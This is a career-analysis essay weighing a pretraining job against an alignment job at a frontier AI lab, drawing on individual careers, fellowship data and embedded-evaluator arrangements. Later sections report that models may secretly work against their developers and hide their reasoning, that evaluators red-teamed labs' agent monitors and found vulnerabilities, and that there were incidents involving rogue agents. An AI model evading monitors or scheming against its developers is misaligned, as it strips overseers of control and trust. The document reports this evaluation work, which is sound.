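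The letter shows that many employees were willing to be identified with a call for caution, but not which of them readers believed. Someone could learn more by sorting the signatories by team and asking legislators or colleagues whose names had impressed them. The resignations are also hard to interpret, because one pretraining researcher became famous but nobody knows how many other worried capabilities engineers left and received no attention. An experiment that attributed identical warnings about AI to people with different job titles would avoid both problems, but no one seems to have run one.

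### Engineers and executives

Colleagues know exactly which team an employee is on and what she has contributed, so her job could matter much more to them than to a senator. Expert 8 in 80,000 Hours' survey thought safety ideas needed support among the people who build models. A pretraining engineer who improved the last two models has shown that she understands the system, so if she objects to a difficult training run, her colleagues know she isn't doing so out of unfamiliarity with the subject.

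Superalignment's history offers some support for this. The team lost its most effective advocate for compute when Sutskever stopped coming to work, even though Leike, also an accomplished researcher, stayed. But Sutskever was a co-founder and board member, so his influence doesn't show what a junior engineer would gain by improving a data pipeline.

Coxon had contributed to GPT-4o, but his case is also weak evidence. He had been at Anthropic for only four months, and colleagues at OpenAI hadn't known him for raising safety concerns. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed, but only after the resignation had become world news. Most employees can't count on such attention, and those who get it have usually already left their company.

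Safety staff can influence capabilities researchers without doing capabilities work themselves. Coxon said he took note over time as members of OpenAI's safety team, including Kokotajlo, left. He continued in pretraining for years, but the departures of people who had studied the danger seem to have been part of what made him reconsider.

An alignment engineer can also earn credibility by writing and shipping safety changes herself. If the changes don't slow the model or break anyone's code, the engineers who run the model will have a reason to listen to her next request. An implementation role on a safety team therefore gives her much of the credibility that people associate with capabilities work. A research role might give her very little, unless her results solve a problem the product teams already have.

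Shares affect credibility differently inside the company, where an alignment researcher who asks for a delayed release can tell her colleagues that the delay will cost her money too. A researcher without shares would find it harder to say she was making the same sacrifice as her colleagues. People in either job can make this argument, so it isn't a reason to choose pretraining.

### Safety organisations and investors

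The alignment job has its clearest advantage with safety organisations. Their hiring managers rely heavily on references from people they trust, and she would work with many of those people every day. Employers could also see from her papers and evaluations how she thinks about alignment. A pretraining engineer would have to show that she could do safety work and perhaps explain why she had spent years on capabilities. Some employers would still value her engineering experience highly, especially if they need someone to run large experiments. Others may share Zvi Mowshowitz's view that career capital doesn't justify capabilities work.

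Investors, by contrast, would probably want evidence that she could manage expensive training runs if she started a company that trained its own models, and the pretraining job would provide it. If the company sold security tools or evaluations, experience on a safety team would be more relevant. The companies former staff have founded are better evidence of what investors value than opinions about AI risk are, and an investor may care more about whether she can build a product than whether her warnings are right.

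### Equity and independence

After she leaves, shares in her old employer could damage her credibility. People may think she is protecting her investment if she defends the company, or raising its value if she warns that the company's models are extremely powerful. Coxon left Anthropic two months before any of his equity vested, and he tried to answer the second accusation by telling Axios that he therefore had nothing to gain by talking up the company. Axios contrasted him with researchers who resigned after years of work, when their stock had presumably vested.

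Giving up the shares made his sincerity more believable because it cost him money. A safety researcher could make the same sacrifice, so this part of his credibility didn't come from his work on pretraining. He accused both Anthropic and OpenAI, and had come to Anthropic because of its reputation for safety. But he still owned shares in OpenAI, so a determined sceptic could say that he would benefit if his criticism damaged Anthropic more.

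Some Anthropic employees who own shares have argued publicly that the money hardly affects their judgement. They worry more about the influence of friends and colleagues who all believe the same thing. Critics reply that people don't notice every influence on their own decisions. Even if an employee is unaffected, an outsider can't confirm it. One employee has made a legally binding pledge to give half of his equity to charity. That reduces what he would personally gain from a rise in the share price, but he would still have a reason to want the price to rise, because the charities would receive more.

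80,000 Hours warns that governments and independent evaluators might also be concerned about an applicant's history at a frontier company, so selling the shares may not satisfy them. A former pretraining engineer might be reluctant to conclude that a model she helped build was dangerous, and a former safety researcher might be just as reluctant to admit that a test she designed was inadequate. An evaluator could keep either of them away from their old employer's models for a few years, but it would then lose their most useful knowledge. Benton's move from Anthropic to METR suggests that having worked on a company's safety team does not disqualify an applicant.

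### Limits on what former staff can say

The non-disparagement agreements that OpenAI used until May 2024 even barred former employees from admitting that the agreements existed. If a former employee hadn't criticized the company, outsiders couldn't tell whether she had no complaints or had agreed not to voice them. This would have made even people who praised OpenAI sincerely less credible. The company ended the practice after a public outcry, but 80,000 Hours thinks that companies might still find ways to pressure people who leave.

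Ordinary confidentiality agreements are harder to abolish because companies have legitimate secrets. Saunders attached to his testimony a letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, that he had signed with other current and former employees of frontier companies. The signatories complained that broad confidentiality agreements let them raise concerns only with the companies that might be failing to address them. Whistleblower laws offered little help because they mostly protect people who report illegal activity, and many of the risks were not yet regulated.

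The signatories asked companies to give up non-disparagement agreements that cover risk, and not to punish critics by interfering with equity they had already earned. They also wanted an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise. They accepted that employees should protect trade secrets and, once this channel existed, should use it before going public. Until then, they thought staff should remain free to take their concerns to the public.

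Confidentiality limits the two jobs in different ways. The pretraining engineer's most distinctive knowledge is how to build the model, which she would rarely need to reveal to warn people. She could give a general opinion, as Coxon did. He rejects the label "whistleblower" because he disclosed no secrets and only said in public what researchers say in private. An alignment researcher is more likely to know about a particular failure, such as a test the company ignored. Describing it would make her a stronger witness but might also expose her to greater legal risk.

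Employees who disclose too early can also lose the job that made them credible. Dugan cites *Wall Street Journal* reporting that OpenAI had fired researchers for allegedly sharing information about rogue agents. When council members asked about this in New York, Dwyer said she hadn't been involved and didn't know whether that was why they were fired. She added that OpenAI had strong policies against retaliating against staff who report safety concerns. Before accepting either offer, the engineer could ask a lawyer which concerns she would be free to take to a regulator, and whether the company could take back her shares if she did.

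## Where people from each kind of team have gone

The engineer can also look at what people who held jobs like her two offers did next. The best-documented careers belong to a few well-known people, several of whom did both kinds of work. Their careers show that some moves are possible, but they are much weaker evidence of how likely she would be to make the same moves.

### Safety staff who stayed in safety

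Paul Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and did some of the foundational work on reinforcement learning from human feedback. He then moved to a nonprofit he founded, the Alignment Research Center, which studies how to align future AI systems with human interests. According to NIST's *Paul Christiano (Fed)* (2024), he also launched a project, now part of METR, to have outsiders evaluate frontier models. He later went into government and has since returned to OpenAI as an overseer.

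By April 2024 he was head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, responsible for designing and running tests for capabilities that matter to national security. The US Department of Commerce mentioned his nonprofit when it announced the appointment. He is now a senior technical adviser at the institute's successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

Some time after OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, and the board committee that oversees the company's safety and security. The Foundation said that as a government adviser he would recuse himself from all matters related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. Evaluations had been a large part of his government work, so joining the board limited what he could do for the government. An alignment researcher can evidently win the trust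 of both a company and a government, but may not be able to work fully for both at once.

Neel Nanda rose quickly without a doctorate. After his undergraduate degree, he had an offer from a trading firm but took a year to do three AI safety internships. He then joined Anthropic's interpretability team when it was very small. He later moved to Google DeepMind, expecting to be an individual researcher, but his team's leader stepped down a few months after he arrived and Nanda took over. He was 26 when he described this to 80,000 Hours.

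He attributed his success mostly to luck. He said that someone who joins a fast-growing field early can become one of its most experienced people very quickly, for reasons that have little to do with ability. The engineer would be joining a much larger field.

### Safety staff who went on to lead capabilities work

Nick Joseph, now Anthropic's head of pretraining, is the clearest example of someone who went from a safety team to running capabilities work. He described his career to 80,000 Hours in May 2024. He was doing computer vision research at Vicarious, an AI company that had turned to robotics, when he applied to OpenAI's safety team, which rejected him twice before hiring him. He spent eight months there, mostly studying how good models would become at writing code, because he thought models that could write code were a first step towards recursive self-improvement.

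Then all of OpenAI's safety team leads left, most of them to start Anthropic, and Joseph followed. Anthropic had no code yet, so everyone was building infrastructure to train models, and he found he was best at making it run faster. He took over the pretraining team when it had five people, and by May 2024 it had more than 40. He was still in charge in May 2026, when Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, joined the team, according to Capital Brief's *OpenAI founding member Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic*.

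A safety job didn't prevent Joseph from reaching one of the most senior capabilities posts in the industry, but it probably did little to prepare him for it. The job lasted only eight months, and he had already spent years on machine learning research. His safety work was also unusually close to capabilities, since it consisted of predicting them.

Dario Amodei and the others who left OpenAI to found Anthropic were already experts in capabilities, so their success can't show what an alignment job alone makes possible. Amodei and his sister Daniela left in late 2020, partly because they thought OpenAI was neglecting safety research in favour of commercial products, according to Fortune (2025). He now runs Anthropic, which trains frontier models. Joseph said that several of Anthropic's founders had done much of the early research on scaling laws, which predict how much a model improves with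 more data and computing power. That research helped lead to GPT-3, and many of the people who built GPT-3 later joined Anthropic.

### Capabilities staff who moved to safety

John Schulman is probably the best-known person to have left OpenAI's product work for alignment research, though his job there already combined safety and capabilities. He co-founded the company and led the post-training of the model behind ChatGPT, according to The Decoder's *John Schulman, OpenAI co-founder and key ChatGPT developer, leaves for Anthropic*. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI co-founder John Schulman joins rival LLM developer Anthropic* reports that he was also OpenAI's head of alignment science when he left. He moved to a job mainly about safety at Anthropic in August 2024, saying he wanted to concentrate more on alignment and return to hands-on technical work.

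Schulman stayed at Anthropic for about six months. By February 2025 he had left for Thinking Machines Lab, a startup run by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer (Fortune, 2025). He became chief scientist of the company, which helps customers train models. He has said that it planned to release its own models in 2026, according to Built In's *Meet Thinking Machines Lab*. Someone with Schulman's reputation can apparently move into safety and out again within a year, but few of the engineers who worked under him could count on doing the same.

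Devin Kim is a clearer case. He was an early employee of xAI, where he led the development of post-training tools and research infrastructure for its Grok models. In June 2026 he became president of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that does research and advocacy on large-scale risks from AI. In *CAIS Names Former xAI Leader Devin Kim President* (2026), the center's executive director, Dan Hendrycks, said it chose Kim because he had built frontier systems, understood the infrastructure that safety research needs, and could explain all of it to people outside the field.

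Those are close to the benefits people hope to get from a capabilities role, and a safety organisation valued them enough to give Kim its second most prominent job. But the explanation comes from a press release, which was bound to present Kim's background as an advantage. An engineer on an interpretability team could also have learned about research infrastructure. Kim had also worked on trust and safety systems at Scale AI before he joined xAI, so the field wasn't entirely new to him.

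Jacob Coxon made a smaller move, from pretraining to safety research within Anthropic. He resigned too soon afterwards for anyone to know how well it would have turned out.

### Founders

People from both kinds of team have started companies. Most of OpenAI's safety leads helped start Anthropic, which had raised more than $7 billion by August 2024. Their interest in safety evidently didn't deter investors, but those investors were also backing people who had helped build GPT-3.

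Murati founded Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025 with Schulman, Barret Zoph, Lilian Weng, Andrew Tulloch and Luke Metz, according to Contrary Research, an investment firm's research arm. By November 2025, soon after releasing its first product, the company was reportedly seeking another $5 billion at a valuation of $50 billion. Investors seem to have placed a high value on the founders' experience building ChatGPT. An alignment researcher with no experience of large training runs would probably struggle to raise that much for a company that trains its own models.

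Founders can also go back to being employees. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Hires Three Staffers From Mira Murati’s AI Startup* (2026) reports that Zoph and Metz returned to OpenAI in January 2026, less than a year after the startup's founding. Niki Parmar, who helped develop the Transformer at Google, co-founded Adept AI and later took a job at Anthropic.

Starting an organization that evaluates AI models takes much less money than training a frontier model, and it depends more on skills people learn on safety teams. Christiano's evaluation project is a precedent, but he already had a doctorate in computer science and had run a team at OpenAI. A new hire is unlikely to be able to do the same after two years of writing evaluation questions.

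### What is known about larger groups

MATS has said that about eight of its alumni work in safety for every one who works in capabilities. The figure appeared in an online discussion without a sample size or a definition of either kind of role, so outsiders can't check it.

In an earlier survey of people who had finished the programme before the winter of 2023–24, 49% were working or interning in alignment or in control, which means methods for limiting the harm that an untrustworthy model could do. Another 29% were doing alignment research independently, and 1.4% were working on capabilities. The first two groups together outnumbered the third by more than 50 to 1. More alumni may have moved into capabilities since then, or people in capabilities jobs may have been less inclined to answer a survey from a safety programme.

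The two figures may also rest on different definitions. MATS at one point listed three alumni under capabilities. One was on Anthropic's pretraining team and another combined pretraining with alignment, but the third was working on startups meant to improve AI safety. With numbers this small, reclassifying one person would change the ratio considerably.

A more recent survey by MATS doesn't resolve the difference. It drew 123 replies from alumni in the third quarter of 2025, mostly from later cohorts. MATS warns that engaged and successful alumni were the most likely to reply. It also groups alumni by type of employer, so a safety researcher and a pretraining engineer at the same frontier company count as the same outcome.

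Even an accurate ratio would only partly answer the engineer's question. MATS alumni chose a safety programme before they chose a job, so the 8 to 1 figure suggests that most people who train for safety work go on to do that work. To learn how a capabilities job affects a career, she would need the same figure for people who wanted to work on safety but took capabilities jobs first.

Nanda's record as a mentor has the same limitation. He had supervised about 50 people in four years. Seven of them were doing important work at frontier companies, and several had important government or regulatory posts. He presumably chose his mentees for their promise, and all of them were doing safety research from the start.

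OpenAI's Superalignment team would be a good group to follow, because its members all had to find new work at about the same time. Of its two leaders, Jan Leike joined Anthropic within months, and Ilya Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024. The careers of the other 25 or so members would be much better evidence of what a safety job leads to for someone who isn't famous.

A researcher could trace most of those 25 from their public profiles and papers, then do the same for a capabilities team of similar size that existed at OpenAI in May 2024. The study would be small, but it would include the people whose careers went badly.

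### Why famous careers mislead

People study these careers because they turned out well. An alignment researcher who left the field after two years doesn't get a long podcast interview, and neither does a pretraining engineer who meant to switch to safety but never did. A list of successes therefore doesn't show how many people tried.

Counting only the people who now hold senior safety posts can make safety and capabilities jobs look like equally good starts when their success rates differ. Suppose that ten people who started in each now hold such posts, but 100 people started in safety and 1,000 in capabilities. Then 10% of those who started in safety reached a senior safety post, compared with 1% of those who started in capabilities.

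That conclusion could also be wrong. Suppose 80 of the 100 safety starters wanted a senior safety post, but only 80 of the 1,000 capabilities starters did. Ten people from each group got one, which is 12.5% of those who wanted it, so the starting job would have made no difference among them. These numbers are invented, but the same 20 names are compatible with all three conclusions.

Another problem is that these careers began when the field was much smaller. Joseph estimated that only tens of people were working on large language models in 2021, compared with thousands by 2024. Companies were small enough then that people did whatever needed doing, and someone on a safety team could pick up a great deal of capabilities experience. A new hire in 2026 is more likely to spend years on one part of a large system.

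Teams still have boundaries, but people sometimes work across them. Before Anthropic launched Claude 3 Opus, Joseph's team didn't have enough people for one critical research project. He asked Ethan Perez, who led some of the company's safety research, for help, and most of Perez's team spent the next two weeks on it. This reassured Joseph that his safety colleagues wanted the company to stay at the frontier. A safety researcher may therefore have done some capabilities work that her CV doesn't show, which makes it harder to say which experience helped her later.

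People's ability is the hardest factor to separate from the effect of their job. Frontier companies reject most applicants, and the people they hire would often have done well elsewhere. Christiano, for example, might have become an influential government adviser if he had worked at a university instead. If able people succeed after starting in either safety or capabilities, their success is no reason to prefer one kind of role over the other.

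### A comparison that would be informative

A better study would follow people who, like the engineer, had offers from both kinds of team, ideally at the same company and in the same year. Since both teams wanted to hire them, they would be more alike in ability than safety and capabilities staff are in general.

People who pick alignment over pretraining probably care more about safety, on average, than people who do the reverse. Researchers would therefore need to ask candidates about their aims, beliefs about risk and career plans before they accepted an offer, and then compare people who gave similar answers. They could learn the most from cases where chance determined which job someone took, for instance because the other team lost its budget for the post.

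After five years, the researchers would try to find everyone, including people who had left AI, and record who was doing safety work and in what job. Because a job title is a poor measure of usefulness, experts could assess samples of each person's work without knowing where that person had started. The researchers would also ask people who weren't working on safety whether they had tried to. A pretraining engineer whom safety teams had rejected lacked some kind of career capital, while one who had lost interest in safety may have experienced value drift, and these problems would need different remedies.

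If 60% of those who took safety jobs were doing valuable safety work after five years, compared with 40% of those who took capabilities jobs, the study would need about 95 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of statistical significance. If the figures were 50% and 40%, it would need almost 400 in each. One company might not have that many candidates with two offers even over several years, so companies would have to pool their records.

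Such a study would also take until 2031 if it started now, and the jobs will have changed a good deal by then. A two-year follow-up would be less conclusive but more useful to someone who has to choose a role this month.

### Moving from one kind of team to the other

If the engineer could switch easily from alignment to pretraining but not back, she would have a reason to start with alignment, since she could still get pretraining experience later if she needed it.

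Joseph's description of the people he hires somewhat supports the view that capabilities teams are easier to enter. He guessed in 2024 that 60% or 70% of his team were stronger in engineering than in research. He thought that someone with a decade of software experience at a technology company could learn the necessary machine learning very quickly. Anthropic had also hired a surprising number of theoretical physicists who had spent some months learning to program well. He didn't require much AI expertise for jobs making code run efficiently on AI chips. A safety engineer who has written production code at the same company should be a stronger candidate than most of these people, though one who has only run small experiments may not be.

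Joseph had more trouble going the other way. Between his applications to OpenAI's safety team, Vicarious let him spend half his working time reading safety papers, and he wrote summaries for Rohin Shah's newsletter on alignment research. Even so, he needed three attempts. But he was applying from outside the company around 2020, when very few safety posts existed anywhere.

People who already work at a frontier company seem to have an easier time switching teams, judging by Coxon's transfer and Anthropic's reassignments in the spring of 2026. A capabilities engineer can probably join a safety team more easily now than in 2020 because the need for implementers has grown, though she might have to accept an implementation role even if she would prefer research.

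The evidence therefore slightly favours starting in safety to keep both options open, though the advantage depends on which alignment job the engineer takes. The small number of MATS alumni in capabilities may reflect what they want to do, so the MATS ratio doesn't show how hard it is to move from safety to capabilities.

Any plan to switch also takes time. Joseph, who defends capabilities work at Anthropic for its direct effects, is sceptical of doing it for career capital. He believes he could have had more impact in 2021 than later, despite being less skilled then, because so few people were working on large models. He also objects that a detour takes up too much of the remaining time if AI progress is fast. This applies equally to an alignment researcher who spends two years in pretraining to fill a gap in her experience. But she would already have done some safety work, whereas an engineer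 who starts in pretraining will have done none if powerful AI arrives before she switches.

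## How hard lab safety roles are to get, and what outside roles offer instead

The engineer is unusual in having an offer from an alignment team. Someone whose only offer is the pretraining job has to compare it with safety work elsewhere. An outside role doesn't come with the company's code or chips, so they have to judge separately what skills, access and credibility it would give them.

### Applicants and places

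Frontier companies don't seem to publish how many people apply for their safety roles. The nearest substitute is data from the fellowships that train people for this work. According to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, the fellowship received 2,203 applications for summer 2026 and made 126 offers (5.7%). An AI model screened out about a tenth of the applicants, scoring cut the rest to 804, and mentors ranked 189 of those.

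A strong engineer has a better chance than 5.7%, since the applicants include people with little relevant experience. But software engineering counts for only about a tenth of the total score on MATS's empirical track, where fellows run experiments. Research skills make up 50% of the score, technical execution 35% and soft skills 15%, and software engineering is 30% of technical execution. MATS also lowers the research score of applicants whose experience isn't directly related to the mentors' projects. If the graders called her experience "distant", she would lose 40% of that score, or up to 20 points out of 100. Years in pretraining might therefore help her less at MATS than in an application for an implementation role.

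A fellowship also doesn't guarantee a job. MATS says that 80% of the alumni who finished before 2025 work in AI safety or security, but that figure includes all employers, not only frontier labs. Some of the hiring managers MATS interviewed said three months was often too short to tell whether a fellow could work independently.

The Anthropic Fellows Program leads more directly to a frontier company. It began with 10 to 15 places, according to *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* (Rumage, 2026). Anthropic says that more than 200 people have taken part since early 2025, and that over 35% of fellows from past cohorts joined the company full-time to work on safety. If that proportion holds for all 200, about 70 people will have got safety jobs this way.

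Anthropic doesn't seem to publish how many people apply to its fellows programme. If the programme were as selective as MATS, and 35% of fellows got jobs there, an applicant would have about a 2% chance of reaching an Anthropic safety team. The real chance could be lower, because the good pay and the possibility of a job could attract more applicants.

Fellows get supervision and about $15,000 a month for computing, but Anthropic told applicants for an earlier cohort that they would mainly use public tools and open-source models. Fellows can gain skills and a trusted reference without seeing much of the company's internal systems. The January 2027 programme has one track for reinforcement learning and another for machine learning systems, according to the University of Southern California's engineering school (USC Viterbi, 2026). Applicants have reason to check the track, because someone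 on either of these might end up doing capabilities work.

Reliable figures for the size of safety teams are even harder to find. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* repeats an estimate from the film *The AI Doc* that more than 20,000 people work on AGI and fewer than 200 specifically on safety. The safety figure looks too low for late 2026, because Anthropic's fellowship alone may have produced more than a third of that number, and the company's interpretability team already had over 25 members in 2025.

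### Demand since the summer of 2026

Safety organisations can't expand quickly even when they have money, because they lack senior people to supervise new staff. The managers MATS Research interviewed in late 2025 therefore wanted hires who could work with little help from the start. Some larger organisations had enough supervisors to grow, but internal headcount limits stopped them.

The supply of mentors has improved since then, at least for fellowships. MATS had 57 mentors for 98 fellows in summer 2025, and a year later it planned for 100 mentors and 120 fellows. But supervising a fellow for a summer is a much smaller commitment than managing an employee.

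The incidents of July 2026 drew attention to safety work, but it is unclear whether they created many vacancies at frontier companies. Anthropic's temporary reassignment of about 150 product engineers had mostly ended before the incidents, so it isn't evidence of new demand. The company also used existing employees for that work, which is encouraging for its own engineers but not for outside applicants.

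There are clearer signs of growth outside the companies. In August, METR announced that it had raised around $71 million in commitments over six months, some of it before the incidents. In the autumn, Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture each said they expected to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. These figures don't show how many people the organizations will hire, and experienced candidates will probably benefit most because supervisors are in short supply.

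### What outside posts offer

80,000 Hours lists two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, among its top alternatives to frontier companies. It also suggests nonprofits that evaluate models, academic groups, and companies that build products with AI without advancing the frontier. The table compares what jobs at these places would give someone who later wants to work on safety. The entries for government, universities and product companies are mostly inferred from the kind of work each does.

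| | Skills | Access | Credibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute; US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Evaluation, threat modelling and how government works | Unreleased models, if companies agree; little about how they were made | High with officials; no company shares to explain |
| METR | Evaluation, testing monitors and investigating incidents | Unreleased models and their written reasoning; much more for a few embedded staff | High with safety organisations; legislators take its evidence |
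| Apollo Research | Testing whether models work against their developers | Selected training data and unreleased models at OpenAI, for a limited time | High with safety organisations |
| Academic groups | Research taste and choosing one's own questions | Mostly open models and public services | High with researchers; depends on publications |
| Companies building on existing models | Production engineering and applied machine learning | Mostly public services | Useful with investors and product engineers; limited on AI risk |

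The government bodies can't match company salaries, so they find it harder to recruit. This may make their posts easier to get, though applicant figures would be needed to confirm it. Working there would also teach the engineer how government works, which neither of the engineer's offers would. Employers told MATS that many technically strong candidates for governance work don't know which agencies exist or how officials make policy, and that people learn much of this only by working in government.

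METR's work shows how much an outsider can see under ordinary arrangements. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the final model, a "railfree" version and access to the model's raw written reasoning. It used all of these through an API, which let it send requests to a model running on the company's computers. Its staff could question the model closely but couldn't watch a training run. OpenAI's legal and communications teams also had to approve the summary before it was published.

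An evaluator at METR may therefore learn a lot about how an unreleased model behaves but little about how the company made it. Access also varies within METR, which has six levels of confidentiality and lets only selected staff see information at the most restricted level (METR, 2026).

Some of METR's work gives staff closer access to AI companies' internal systems. In March 2026, METR reported that an employee had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents. In October, it reported that another employee had done the same at OpenAI with someone from Redwood Research, a nonprofit. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities. This work is close to what a company's security team does, so it would teach many of the same skills.

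It can also help people get heard in government. METR's president, Chris Painter, gave the US Senate written testimony on the Hugging Face incident in September. According to METR's *Featured Research*, the organisation accepts no payment for its evaluations, though companies provide access and free use of their models. That makes METR more independent than a paid contractor, but it still depends on companies for access.

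Whether an outside post is a good substitute for the pretraining job depends on what the engineer wants to do later. If she wants to design tests for a regulator, METR or a government institute would probably give her most of what she needs, including experience she wouldn't get in pretraining. If she wants to check companies' claims about their training runs, r would be low for every post in the table, because none involves work on a large run. A product company would teach her much of the production engineering that safety teams lack, and she would contribute less to acceleration there than in pretraining.

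### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators, meaning outside researchers who work inside the company with access like an employee's. Sam Altman then promised the same at OpenAI. If the companies do this properly, someone could get the access that comes with a lab safety role without being employed by the lab.

Anthropic has gone further in carrying out its promise. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that since October, six METR employees have had company hardware, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic encourages employees to share information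 with the six as they would with a colleague working on alignment risks.

METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's permission. Anthropic can insist on narrow redactions, but METR can object to them publicly. Anthropic gives its other evaluators less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs approval to publish.

These terms followed a dispute over what evaluators could publish. As recently as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over it, according to unnamed sources in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic said that account didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't asking to approve the full text of reports.

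OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as offering "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including source code and training data. The individual agreements are narrower than that sounds. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out their terms:

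- Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, studying whether models could secretly work against the company and whether its safeguards would notice.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. A broader assessment of the company's monitors is still under discussion.
- Transluce has six weeks to examine the tests OpenAI uses after training, and can't publish results about models that OpenAI only uses internally.
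- Goodfire will help monitor and debug training runs, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

Mowshowitz welcomes the work but argues that it falls well short of Altman's pledge, partly because none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, objects in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. Only two of the four groups seem free to talk to employees. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

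OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no established standards yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to more people. The agreements improve on earlier arrangements. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that outside investigators had only six days on site after the Hugging Face incident. But an assessor who can't read Slack or choose whom to talk to has less access than an OpenAI alignment researcher, so OpenAI has kept only part of its promise.

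The number of places matters as much to the engineer as the terms. METR's team at Anthropic and Apollo's at OpenAI have 12 members in total, and both organisations will probably choose experienced staff. A junior job at METR wouldn't give her the same access, because the team at Anthropic works separately even from METR colleagues who collaborate with the company on other projects.

An embedded post could also limit where she can work next. Companies fear that evaluators will take secrets to competitors, and one proposal would stop anyone embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. The protocols in OpenAI's announcement include cool-off periods, so she should ask how long she would have to wait before joining or evaluating a rival.

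An outside evaluator's credibility would depend on which organization she joined. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody should assess a lab while doing other significant business with it. Anthropic chose Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and pays it directly for the work, although the two companies already run a joint business group. An Accenture employee might learn as much as one at METR, but outsiders would have more reason to doubt her conclusions.

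### Moving into safety from another job

Someone who can't get a lab safety role now might take a related job and move into one later. The fellowships have the best record of people making this move, and there is little evidence for the other routes.

Security is the most obvious entry point for an ordinary software engineer. The largest documented example is Anthropic's temporary reassignment of product engineers to security. It shows that a company will trust product engineers with security work in an emergency, but not that they can expect to stay in those roles. There seems to be no public record of how many security engineers later move into alignment research.

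Getting into a fellowship through infrastructure looks harder. MATS made offers to six of the 277 applicants who selected its compute infrastructure track, the lowest rate of any track. Since applicants could choose several tracks, some of the six may have taken places in other tracks. Nanda's remark that an engineering team in Google DeepMind's safety group would welcome strong engineers is more promising, but it doesn't show how many people the team has hired.

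There is even less evidence that an evaluation or monitoring job on a product team helps people reach a safety team, since nobody seems to have published a case of someone making that move. The job could still be good preparation, because the engineer would write production code and learn how monitors fail. METR's findings at Anthropic and OpenAI suggest that both companies need people who can fix monitors. But if the team only looks for failures that annoy customers, she would get little practice with models that hide what they are doing.

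The evidence for internal transfers is somewhat better. Companies told MATS that they fill most implementation posts from their own engineers, and Jacob Coxon transferred within months of joining. The number of people who asked to transfer and were turned down is unknown.

Anyone who accepts a pretraining job on the understanding that she can transfer to the safety team later should ask how many people made that move last year and whether her manager could block it. She should also ask the safety team what would persuade it to take her. If it wants researchers, two years at METR might help her more than two years in pretraining, because she would have safety work to show and a reference from someone the team trusts. If it wants implementers, knowing the company's systems could count for more.

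## The costs of each role and when the extra career capital is worth them

While building career capital, the engineer will also be helping a company build something she considers dangerous. The case for the alignment job depends on her doing less harm there than in pretraining, and some good as well. Defenders of capabilities roles doubt that she would do less harm, because they think one engineer hardly changes the pace of AI. Some critics of the companies also doubt it, because they think the alignment job is harmful too.

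### How capabilities work could do harm

The usual objection to the pretraining job is that it would bring forward the arrival of more powerful AI and so leave less time to prepare. 80,000 Hours finds this argument very powerful and applies it to most jobs at frontier companies, including sales and fundraising, because anything that makes a company more successful helps it build the next model. Its rule of thumb is to avoid work that mainly speeds up progress towards transformative AI (AI powerful enough to change society profoundly) while nobody has worked out how to build it safely. But it doesn't treat the rule as decisive in every case.

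In 80,000 Hours' survey, Expert 3 gave an example of how lost time could matter. Suppose a safety problem takes 20 years to solve without AGI to study and 10 years with it, and humanity has only five years after inventing AGI before somebody causes a catastrophe. Researchers who wait for AGI will solve only half the problem in that time. To succeed, they need to do the other half before AGI arrives, which takes ten years. If AGI arrives after nine years, 5% of the work will be unfinished at the deadline. The example assumes that extra researchers can't make up the lost year, which is true of only some problems.

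In August 2024, 80,000 Hours thought that training larger models on more data contributed the most to AI progress, with better architectures, algorithms and data quality perhaps also playing a large part, and that fine-tuning and applications contributed less. That ranking is a reason for the engineer to decline the pretraining offer, but it may be out of date for post-training, which OpenAI now treats as a source of new capabilities.

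Slower progress could also backfire. If researchers slow down while chip factories keep expanding, they may later have far more computing power than they have learned to use (a "hardware overhang"), and AI could then improve very suddenly. 80,000 Hours takes this possibility seriously, but points out that Sam Altman has weakened OpenAI's argument for gradual progress by pursuing large ventures to expand the supply of computing power. Expert 4 saw another possible benefit of getting AGI sooner: fewer companies would be building it at the critical time. But people worried about risk would have had less time to reach senior posts.

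Nobody has a reliable estimate of these effects, so it is hard to know how much harm a month's acceleration does. But the overhang argument seems weaker now than it did in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power more than quadrupled in 2025, which suggests the company is already using new chips about as fast as it can get them.

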